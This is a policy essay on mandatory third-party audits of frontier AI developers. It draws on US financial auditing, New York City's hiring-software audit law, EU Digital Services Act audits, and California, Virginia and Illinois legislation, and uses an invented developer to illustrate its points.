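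Rotating auditors limits how close they become to their clients. US law requires the partner in charge of a listed company's audit to change every five years, but the company can keep the same firm indefinitely. Three former SEC chairmen supported compulsory rotation of firms in 2002, but Congress did not require it. For frontier AI, yearly rotation would waste the months an auditor spends learning the developer's systems. A single three-year term with no renewal would give the auditor time to learn them, without the incentive to please the developer to keep the contract.

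### Who audits the auditors?

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) supervises the firms that audit listed companies. Congress created the nonprofit through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The board registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects samples of completed audits, and can fine a firm or bar it from the market. The SEC appoints its members and must approve its standards. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee.

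The fee pays only for the supervisor. A listed company still chooses and pays its own auditor, through a committee of directors independent of its managers. The PCAOB model therefore works mainly by raising p and leaves s largely unchanged.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, which could pay higher salaries than the government and still be backed by law. To keep the industry from capturing it, they would draw many board members from outside both AI and auditing, and they suggest that several governments could appoint members. They also propose testing audit quality by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access.

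If there are five audits a year and one is repeated in full, each has a 20% chance of being repeated. For an auditor with five equal clients, s is also 20%, so this would only just offset the temptation to be lenient, even if the second auditor caught every lenient report. Partially re-checking all five audits would probably achieve more for the same money. Combining supervision with assignment by a regulator would be better still.

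California's scheme is less ambitious. AB 1405 requires a state agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from then on unregistered auditors can't sell or conduct audits of compliance with state law. The agency can investigate alleged violations, remove auditors from the registry and refer cases to the attorney general. It expected an earlier version of the scheme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

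Members of the public can report misconduct, but complaints are a poor way to detect leniency. Larkfield won't complain about an auditor who was too lenient, and outsiders don't see the evidence the auditor ignored. An employee of the audit firm is the most likely person to report leniency, and AB 1405 protects such employees from retaliation.

### Should auditors be liable for their mistakes?

Larkfield might sue an auditor over a harsh report that drove customers away, while the victims of a disaster might sue over a lenient one. Fear of being sued by Larkfield makes an auditor more lenient, so there is a good case for protecting findings made in good faith from such lawsuits. The threat of a lawsuit from victims, up to a point, makes an auditor more careful.

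Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors have far less capital than developers and could rationally refuse to audit the riskiest systems, which most need checking. They recommend narrow legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as either the auditor or the developer can still be held liable.

Liability can't do much to discipline a small nonprofit auditor, which can't pay out more than it has. Capping damages at a multiple of the audit fee would still give auditors a reason to be careful without driving them all out of the market. Holding individuals responsible may also help. Illinois will require the lead auditor to sign the report, and Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that such signatures improve results.

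### Private regulators that compete for clients

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, propose that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy regulatory services from one of these regulators, which could be a business or a nonprofit. Private regulators would have a much larger role than auditors, who check companies against existing rules, because they would also design the rules and the methods for enforcing them.

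Suppose the government decided that no model may substantially increase a novice's chance of making a biological weapon. One private regulator might require laboratory trials before release, and another might rely on monitoring how customers use the model. Larkfield would choose between them on price and convenience. In theory both would have to meet the government's target, so they would compete to find cheaper ways of meeting it.

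Licensing private regulators is appealing because the government needs less technical knowledge. It doesn't have to write technical rules that are out of date within a year, and private regulators can pay the salaries AI experts expect. One private regulator could also hold licences in several countries. In 2024, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt argued for a market in AI testing companies.

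The obvious objection is that competition between regulators would lower standards. Larkfield would prefer the regulator that demanded least, so a strict regulator would lose clients to a lax one. Hadfield and Clark reply that private regulators don't compete on how well they meet public goals, because the government oversees the results and can revoke a licence.

This reply works only if the government can see the results. For common harms it often can. If one private regulator's clients had twice as many car crashes as another's, the difference would soon show up in the statistics. Catastrophes are too rare for this. Suppose the target is a yearly risk of at most 1 in 1,000 among a regulator's clients, and a lax regulator allows 1 in 100. The lax regulator still has a 90% chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years, compared with 99% for one that meets the target. A decade without a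 catastrophe would therefore give the government almost no evidence about whether a regulator was lax, and revoking its licence after a catastrophe would be too late.

A government could get more useful evidence from more common problems, such as near misses, weak safeguards or errors that a second examiner finds, but officials would need much of the technical knowledge that the market was supposed to make unnecessary. Revocation is also a less credible threat when there are only two or three private regulators, because closing one could leave its clients without a regulator and its rivals with little competition. Hadfield and Clark accept in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that the approach won't work in all circumstances, and catastrophic risk from frontier AI looks like one of the harder cases.

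### What California and Virginia enacted

California's SB 813 began as a version of this idea. In March 2025, the bill would have rewarded developers that took part with immunity from civil claims over harm caused by a model that a private "multistakeholder regulatory organization" had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The attorney general would have chosen the certifying bodies.

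Immunity would have made the race to the bottom worse. If a certificate could block a billion-dollar claim, Larkfield would want the easiest one to get, and the people it harmed would bear the losses from any mistake. By May 2025, legislators had reduced the immunity to a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, as the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) records. Victims could have challenged that presumption in court.

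The version that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 has neither protection. A court can treat an audit done to a recognised standard as relevant to a claim, but not as conclusive. The full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them or ending their designation. The grounds the agency must consider include conflicts of interest, false statements and lapses in cybersecurity. An IVO can take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

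SB 813 therefore creates a list of accredited IVOs, but no developer has to hire one. Removing the legal shield was right, but it also removed the main reason for a developer to take part. Larkfield might still want an IVO's report to reassure customers or to use as evidence in court, but it could choose not to request one if it expected the report to be bad.

Business groups had told legislators that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked professional standards, and the new laws partly address that complaint. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system with more required or expected audits. BSA, a software industry group, objected that designation by a single state could pull California away from international standards, though SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing standards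 where practicable.

Virginia's law only orders a study, which is much less than its publicity suggests. The original bill would have let organisations apply for an IVO licence, according to Legilist's *SB 384* (2026). Fathom (2026), which sponsored SB 813, celebrated the signing in April as making Virginia the first state to advance the IVO framework through legislation. It reported votes of 84–14 and 40–0, but such margins are easier to win for a study than for a licensing scheme.

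The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026) rightly requires a state technology commission to study whether levels of risk can be measured. The commission must also examine existing standards, other states' practices and the cost, and report by November 1, 2026. If it recommends a framework, it must assess whether licensing is feasible and which agency could run it. The federal proposals of 2026 go further and would license IVOs directly.

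### Auditors whom nobody appointed

Some of the most useful checks on AI have come from people who had no contract with the company they were examining. Raji and colleagues point to academics, journalists and civil society groups who exposed biased systems for hiring, policing and tenant screening. Such outsiders don't need the company's approval and can investigate harms it would prefer not to measure.

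Outside auditors can also correct official testers. For years, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested facial recognition software without measuring how error rates differed between demographic groups. NIST began measuring this after an outside audit called Gender Shades, and it found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely to be misidentified than white men. CAISI, the federal body that tests frontier models, is part of NIST.

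Raji and colleagues compared audits in fields such as finance, health care and environmental protection. In every system they surveyed, auditors had some way to see confidential information, which outsiders studying AI usually lack. Anyone with an account can probe a released model for weak safeguards, but outsiders usually can't check the developer's test logs. They also can't control how a company uses their work. For example, Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised that it had achieved perfect accuracy using a civil liberties group's test method, although many of the complaints against it were about how it had collected photos of people's faces.

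Outside researchers who probe a model's safeguards may break the developer's terms of use, and could lose their accounts or be sued. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith testing, provided researchers disclose their findings responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. Developers could promise most of this in their own terms without waiting for a law. If Larkfield did so, a university biologist could test the released model and publish evidence that it helps with dangerous work. This would give a regulator a reason to re-examine an appointed auditor's report that found no problems.

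## What have compulsory audits achieved elsewhere?

Governments already require outside audits of hiring software, large online platforms and company accounts, with mixed results. In New York City, researchers found few audits of hiring software and couldn't tell how many employers had broken the law. In the European Union, auditors have given nearly every large platform at least one negative opinion, but one platform rejected its auditor's advice and then hired a different auditor. Audits of company accounts in the United States have the strictest supervision of the three, yet in 2023 inspectors found serious gaps in 26% of the audits they checked at the four largest audit firms.

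### Hiring software in New York City

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law applies to software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions. An employer can't use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for racial and sex bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies use a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

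For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students to look for these audits in autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began. The students acted like job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of the 391 employers checked, 18 had published an audit that the students could find, and 13 had published a notice to candidates. Most of the employers sampled hire Cornell University graduates, so the figures may not hold for other kinds of work.

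The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software. For those that do, the law requires an audit only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Each employer judges for itself whether it meets these conditions. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

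Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law or is exempt. So nobody can calculate how many employers are disobeying the law, or find out from the published audits whether the law has reduced discrimination.

Employers with bad results also had a reason to hide them. A low impact ratio could help someone sue for discrimination, which might cost the employer far more than the city's maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it.

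The city was poorly prepared to find violations. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the head of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law when it passed. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The department had found one problem among 32 companies, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Of the test calls the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department.

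Timko and Schmidt, whose firm carries out many of these bias audits, add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one test caller to complain to the employer in question. The department fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Relying on complaints is a poor approach for this law in particular, because candidates rarely know whether a tool has scored them, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score.

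New York City may enforce its law more strictly. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) says the department that enforces it has a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. More investigators would catch more employers that ignore the law, but they would still have to work out how each employer weighs its scores. Connecticut's legislature borrowed parts of the city's law but dropped the compulsory audit. From October 2027, employers there must give written notice of the tools they use, and courts hearing discrimination claims may consider any testing for bias (Cunningham and Witt, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026).

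### Large online platforms in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates each one by name, so a company can't decide for itself that it is exempt.

Each platform hires its own auditor, who gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", Article 37 of the act (reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*) requires the auditor to recommend specific measures and a deadline for them. The platform then publishes a report on what it has done about the recommendations.

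The table compares the first two rounds, using figures from *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026). All three authors work for KPMG, which audits some of the platforms.

| | First round (late 2024) | Second round (late 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms with published audits | 19 | 21 |
| Platforms with negative opinions | 18 | 19 |
| Opinions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
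| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Counting platforms with negative opinions makes compliance look worse than it was, because each platform has dozens of obligations and failing one is enough to be counted. In the second round, only the adult site Stripchat got a fully positive report. Content moderation obligations received the most negative opinions, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports*.

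The share of negative opinions on individual obligations nearly halved, but this doesn't show that platforms became safer. They may have learned what paperwork auditors want. The percentages also exclude obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion, so the figures would appear to improve if an auditor moved from a negative opinion to no conclusion.

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes how FTI Consulting, the first auditor of X (formerly Twitter), gave negative opinions on parts of the company's risk management. In one instance, X claimed to have assessed the risks from its use of data but couldn't produce the assessment. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk management, arguing that the European Commission was still investigating it and might interpret the law differently. X hired BDO for the second audit, and BDO gave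 no opinion on matters the Commission was investigating.

BDO was following guidance from an industry group that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG, which did 17 of the first 19 audits. The group argues that the Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen. For this reason, auditors in the first round withheld opinions on the risk management duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The public therefore learns least from an audit when a regulator already suspects a breach. The guidance seems mistaken, since an auditor could give an opinion on the evidence it has and state that the Commission may have more. Switching auditors was at least rare, as only X and AliExpress did so among the 19 companies in both rounds.

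Auditors were also unsure what to measure. The act requires platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as those to public health and civic debate, without defining how much risk is too much. Albert found that most auditors therefore checked whether a platform had documented a process. For example, platforms must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a "critical impact". At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies for deciding when this applied, but they didn't identify any past launch that should have triggered an assessment. A frontier AI auditor would have the same trouble if a developer's framework required further tests after any "significant" increase in a model's abilities.

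Some of the benchmarks in the first audits came from the platforms themselves, according to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). Even the more factual duties were difficult to audit. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined the first 19 sets of reports and found significant problems in how auditors verified platforms' transparency practices. More specific standards may help, such as the Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2025 on protecting children online, which auditors could use as a benchmark in the third round, covering 2025–26.

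There is little evidence that the audits changed what platforms do. The clearest changes came from the Commission, which fined X €120 million in December 2025 over misleading verification badges and poor advertising transparency, and obtained binding commitments from TikTok on advertising. Audits may have added to the evidence in such cases, but they didn't prompt the one against X, which the Commission opened in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports came out.

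### Company accounts in the United States

The PCAOB, which supervises American audit firms, publishes how many of the audits it inspects at each firm had serious deficiencies. A deficiency is serious if the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The company's accounts may still be correct, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte. If an auditor accepted the date on Larkfield's test report without opening the log, the audit would have this kind of deficiency even if Larkfield had finished the test.

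| Year of inspection | Inspected audits by the four largest firms with serious deficiencies |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

The figures up to 2024 come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. The 2025 figure comes from *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026), which also reports much higher rates at the next two firms, BDO (34%) and Grant Thornton (33%). Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 46% of audits in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Audits of brokerage firms did worse still, with faults in 66% of those inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

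These rates don't describe the average audit, because the PCAOB selects many audits for inspection because of their risk. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which gives the audit industry's view, also cautions that inspections aren't a full assessment of a firm's quality. Even so, it is discouraging that inspectors still find so many weak audits more than twenty years after Congress created the PCAOB. Without the inspections, few people outside the audit firms would have known about these weak audits.

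The sudden fall to 8% may be due more to the inspectors than to the auditors. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, makes this case in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). If earlier improvements had continued, the rate would have been about 14% to 17%. At Ernst & Young, it fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% and then 5%. Kramer puts the odds of a fall that large happening by chance across the four firms at 1 in 14,000.

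Meanwhile, the SEC had cut the PCAOB's budget and staff and replaced all but one of its board members. The PCAOB published a staff study to explain the previous year's improvement but did not publish one for this much larger improvement. Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings after firms objected, but admits that this is speculation about a confidential process. Whatever the explanation, a deficiency rate depends on how strict the inspectors are as well as how good the auditors are. If an agency supervised AI auditors, it would need to publish its inspection methods and any findings it withdrew so that outsiders could tell whether a lower rate reflected better audits or more lenient inspections.

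### Do audits of internal controls improve reporting?

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a listed company to assess its internal controls, the procedures meant to keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. Larger companies must also have an outside auditor report on those controls. This is the closest accounting equivalent to auditing an AI developer's safety procedures.

*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) used a size threshold to measure the law's effects. American companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands could delay compliance. A company with $74 million is much like one with $76 million, so if companies on either side of the threshold diverge once only the larger ones have to comply, the law is probably the cause. Foreign companies below a separate threshold of $700 million could delay the auditor's report.

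Iliev found that section 404 made companies report their earnings more conservatively, which suggests that they had less room to inflate their profits. But compliance was expensive, and on balance section 404 reduced the market value of small companies. The study is strong evidence about companies near the threshold but much weaker evidence about giant ones. Market value also leaves out benefits to anyone other than a company's shareholders, such as investors who trust the whole market more.

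The wider evidence on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is less clear. *SOX after Ten Years*, a review of research on the act, concluded that financial reporting seemed to have improved but that the evidence that the act caused the improvement was weak. It also found the research inconclusive on whether the act did more good than harm overall. In 2010 Congress exempted smaller companies from the auditor's report on controls, after complaints that the cost would drive them off the stock market or deter them from joining it (Agulnik, *Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404's Effect on Financial Reporting Quality*, 2010).

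### What did the more successful schemes have in common?

| | Hiring software | Online platforms | Company accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a clear standard? | A formula, but no minimum result | Only for narrower duties | Yes, detailed accounting and auditing standards |
| Can a company define itself out? | Yes, by how it describes its decisions | No, the Commission designates platforms | Only by leaving the stock market |
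| Can a reader act on the report? | In theory, but the city department lacked expertise | Yes, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Yes, both the SEC and investors |
| Does anyone check the auditor? | Not routinely | Not routinely | Yes, the PCAOB |

The laws differ in too many ways for this comparison to show how much each condition matters. The Gujarat experiment is better evidence for two of them. Re-checks were part of the package that made auditors more honest, and the dirtiest plants, which had most to fear from the regulator, cut pollution most. The platform audits provide part of the case for a clear standard. Auditors gave consistently favourable opinions on the duty to keep risk assessment records, except at X, where FTI couldn't verify that the records existed. They were far more hesitant about whether platforms had assessed the risks well.

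A clear standard isn't enough if nobody has to meet it. New York's law gives an exact formula for the impact ratio but sets no minimum, so even a perfect audit may change nothing. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the law also lets the auditor decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

For frontier AI, legislators seem most likely to overlook the condition that a company shouldn't be able to decide for itself that the law doesn't cover it. Because there is so little public data on computing power, outsiders might not know whether a developer that published no audit was breaking the law or was below the threshold, which would be null compliance again. A state could avoid this by requiring any AI developer above a set revenue to report its largest training run confidentially, and then publishing a list of the companies covered.

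### Does a clean report create false confidence?

Critics of compulsory audits worry that a clean report makes people trust a product more than the evidence justifies. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) documents an example in the hiring software audits, based on 116 that employers and software vendors had published by November 2024. Auditors could use test data when there weren't enough data on real applicants, and some made up applicants' scores with a random number generator. With random scores, about half of any large group will score above the median, so every impact ratio will be close to 1, however the tool treats real people.

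Missing data were a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, giving an impact ratio of 0.9, but 50 more applicants didn't state their sex. If they were all women the tool rejected, the true ratio would be (45/150) / (50/100) = 0.6. This worst case is unlikely, but under the same kind of assumption, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check might have been below 0.8. When they assumed that applicants with missing data resembled the others, the share was 28%.

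One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though it lacked data on the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published case in which that auditor had failed a tool. A vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", which an audit of impact ratios can't establish even with perfect data.

The study doesn't measure how many employers or candidates believed such claims, and vendors could have made them without an audit. Publication also allowed the researchers to find the flaws. But a weak audit can mislead anyone who treats it like a strong one. Suppose 20 of 100 developers have broken their frameworks. An auditor who catches 80% of breaches, with no false alarms, gives clean reports to 84 developers, of which 4 (about 5%) have an undetected breach. An auditor who catches only 10% gives clean reports to 98 developers,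 of which 18 (about 18%) have an undetected breach, which is barely better than the 20% risk without any audit.

An agency that cancelled its own inspection because of a clean report might be right to do so with the first auditor but wrong to with the second. It therefore needs to know how often the auditor misses problems, which it can learn only by re-checking some of the work. Banning reports that say only "pass" would also help. Larkfield's auditor could state that it had checked ten of forty tests and found those ten complete, so readers would know it hadn't checked the other thirty.

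### What do the costs imply for size thresholds?

Much of an audit's cost is fixed, so audits burden small companies most. A moderately thorough AI audit might cost $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a developer at the state laws' threshold of $500 million, but 20% for a start-up with $5 million in revenue. Iliev's results support exempting the start-up because of the cost, but give little reason to exempt the larger developer. A company with $490 million in revenue also has little reason to stay below the threshold to avoid a $1 million bill.

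But the benefits of auditing AI developers don't shrink with company size as they do in accounting. When a small listed company falsifies its accounts, the losses fall mainly on its investors and creditors, and the company's size roughly limits them. A small developer's model could help someone make a biological weapon just as a large developer's could. A developer's revenue is therefore a poor guide to whether its model is dangerous, even though it is a good guide to whether the developer can afford an audit.

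The mismatch matters most for a new company that has raised billions of dollars but has few sales. It could train a frontier model and easily pay for an audit, yet fall below a revenue threshold. Counting spending on computing as well as revenue would bring such a company under the rule. A training run above 10^26 operations probably costs tens of millions of dollars or more, so few companies that can afford one would struggle to pay for a basic compliance audit. For the few that would, a legislature could require a cheaper check of the test logs for the most dangerous risks.

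## Why did Illinois require audits when California and New York did not?

California's legislature voted for yearly audits two years before Illinois did, but they were part of SB 1047, a much larger bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. Legislators in California and New York then wrote audit duties into less demanding bills, but removed them amid industry opposition. Illinois probably succeeded because its audit requirement was more modest and because OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

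### The audit duty in SB 1047

In early June 2024, audits under SB 1047 were optional. The bill would have created a state body, the Frontier Model Division, to accredit auditors for developers that wanted one. An Assembly committee then proposed making audits compulsory, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). From 2028, developers would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before releasing a model or using it commercially.

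Under the bill, a developer that couldn't get certified by any accredited auditor would have had to keep its model off the market, which is close to licensing by private auditors. The committee insisted that the bill did not create a state-sponsored licensing regime, which was true in the sense that no official would have approved models.

The Division would have had a lot of power, since it would have accredited the auditors and could have changed the computing threshold that decided which models the bill covered. The committee therefore placed it under a five-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed three members, one each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, and the two houses of the legislature would have chosen the other two. Fees would have covered the Division's costs.

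A later draft, the California Legislature's *Bill Text*, replaced the certificate with a yearly audit starting in 2028. The final version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), moved the start of the audits to January 1, 2026 and dropped the Division. It kept the Board and expanded it to nine members, including experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. No member could have a financial interest in a company the Board regulated.

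The Board's main job would have been to approve rules written by another agency, including binding rules for audits. Those rules weren't due until January 2027, so for the first year auditors would have had only "best practices" to follow.

The audit in SB 1047 covered all of the bill's main safety duties, including the duties to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place and not to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An auditor could hardly check either of these without deciding how much risk was reasonable. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, had tested its model for biological risks with only 200 multiple-choice questions from textbooks. An auditor would have had good grounds to object, even if Larkfield had never promised more thorough testing.

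### Who opposed SB 1047, and why Newsom vetoed it

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The committee argued for the bill by saying that it applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train, and mostly required risk assessments that developers already claimed to carry out. The committee also quoted an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies wrote that the companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

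The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The Chamber of Commerce's main arguments, as the committee reported them, weren't about audits. It argued that developers could find out whether a model lacked dangerous capabilities only by training it, but had to establish this before training to qualify for an exemption. It also argued that the shutdown requirement, and liability for what other people did with a model, would discourage developers from publishing their models' weights. The committee partly agreed, removing the exemption and limiting the shutdown requirement to copies that the developer controlled.

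OpenAI still opposed the bill after these changes, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024). But Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said in a statement quoted by CIO Dive that he had worked with Anthropic and open-source advocates to improve it.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". It would also have imposed strict standards on large models even when they performed basic tasks. Newsom mentioned the Board when describing the bill, but criticised neither the Board nor the audits. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe, and thought it might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

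A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also uses computing power to decide which models it covers. So how heavy SB 1047's duties were seems to have mattered more to him than its size thresholds, which probably weren't decisive. He had also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so the state had more to lose than most if it drove them away.

### How the audit duty left SB 53 and the RAISE Act

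The working group that Newsom convened after the veto published its report in June 2025. According to CSIS, the report emphasised transparency and proposed third-party evaluations, in which independent experts would test a model's performance, safety and vulnerabilities. Unlike an audit, these evaluations would not check whether the developer had followed its own framework.

The report still gave legislators an argument for letting outsiders check developers' work. Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 announcement of a broader SB 53, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, cited the report's "trust, but verify" approach. That month, legislators added a requirement that developers hire an outside assessor, but they removed it before the final vote. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the bill was weakened after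 lobbying by the technology industry.

SB 53 kept a requirement that developers disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. A developer that used none can comply by saying so.

Much the same happened in New York. According to CSIS, the first version of the RAISE Act included an audit requirement, which met fierce opposition. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, gives a slightly different account, in which the state initially passed the requirement and then quietly dropped it after months of negotiations with heavy industry influence. Whichever account is right, the law that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 did not require audits.

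### What Illinois requires

Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced an earlier version of the Illinois act, SB 3312, in February 2026. It followed California's law closely, and included a public computing project called ILCompute, after California's CalCompute. The state Senate passed SB 315, the bill that became law, on May 21 after four floor amendments, and the legislature completed its passage on May 29, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*.

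Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with Section 10 of the act. This duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. Section 10 requires safety frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of the risks from internal use, and it bans misleading statements. It also lets developers redact published documents only for certain reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or public safety.

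The auditor must judge whether the developer "substantially complied". The report must describe any material deviations, explain the reasons for them and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge of compliance have real authority. It must list who took part in the audit and any conflicts of interest, and explain the methods and kinds of information used. The lead auditor signs the report.

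The developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. It is entitled to unredacted versions of the developer's published documents and to any other material it reasonably needs.

But the developer can require the auditor to read this material on its premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions are reasonable for a list of dangerous test questions. If Larkfield applied them to its test logs, though, the auditor might struggle to defend a finding that Larkfield disputed, because the auditor would have no copy of the evidence.

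Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the act.

### What the Illinois act leaves open

It is unclear how far the auditor should judge whether a framework is good enough. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reads the act as requiring only a check that the developer followed its own framework. Cooley thinks developers will also have to show that their safeguards work.

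NYU Stern's reading fits the text better. Section 10 requires the developer to describe how it approaches ten subjects, such as setting risk thresholds and securing model weights, but sets no standard for how good these approaches must be. Before releasing a model, the developer must review whether its safeguards are adequate. The auditor can check that this review took place but isn't required to repeat it.

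The auditor may still have to judge adequacy in one respect, because Section 10 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and the auditor has to consider whether the developer has made any. If Larkfield told the public that its model gave novices no useful help with weapons, and its only evidence was 200 textbook questions, the auditor would have to consider whether the claim was misleading. Larkfield could reply that it made the claim reasonably and in good faith, which the act accepts as a defence. A developer could also avoid the problem by making weaker claims.

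Vague frameworks are a bigger weakness. NYU Stern gives the example of a developer saying it "may also solicit external expert input", which it can't violate whether or not it seeks any. The act doesn't require safety protocols to be specific enough for a third party to tell whether the developer followed them, as SB 1047 would have.

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but there is no generally accepted standard for auditing frontier AI. DLA Piper notes that the act doesn't define "internal controls" either. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have filled such gaps with binding rules, but the Illinois audit clause leaves them to the auditors. NYU Stern suggests that the Illinois agency could issue non-binding guidance, which would help, especially if it appeared before the first audits.

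State officials might not see the full report. DLA Piper found no explicit right for any state body to obtain an unredacted copy, although SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general that right. The Illinois act exempts unredacted reports held by officials from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to have some. An attorney general who sued a developer could presumably demand the report as evidence. But if Larkfield had blacked out the most important finding as a trade secret, the attorney general would have difficulty deciding whether to sue.

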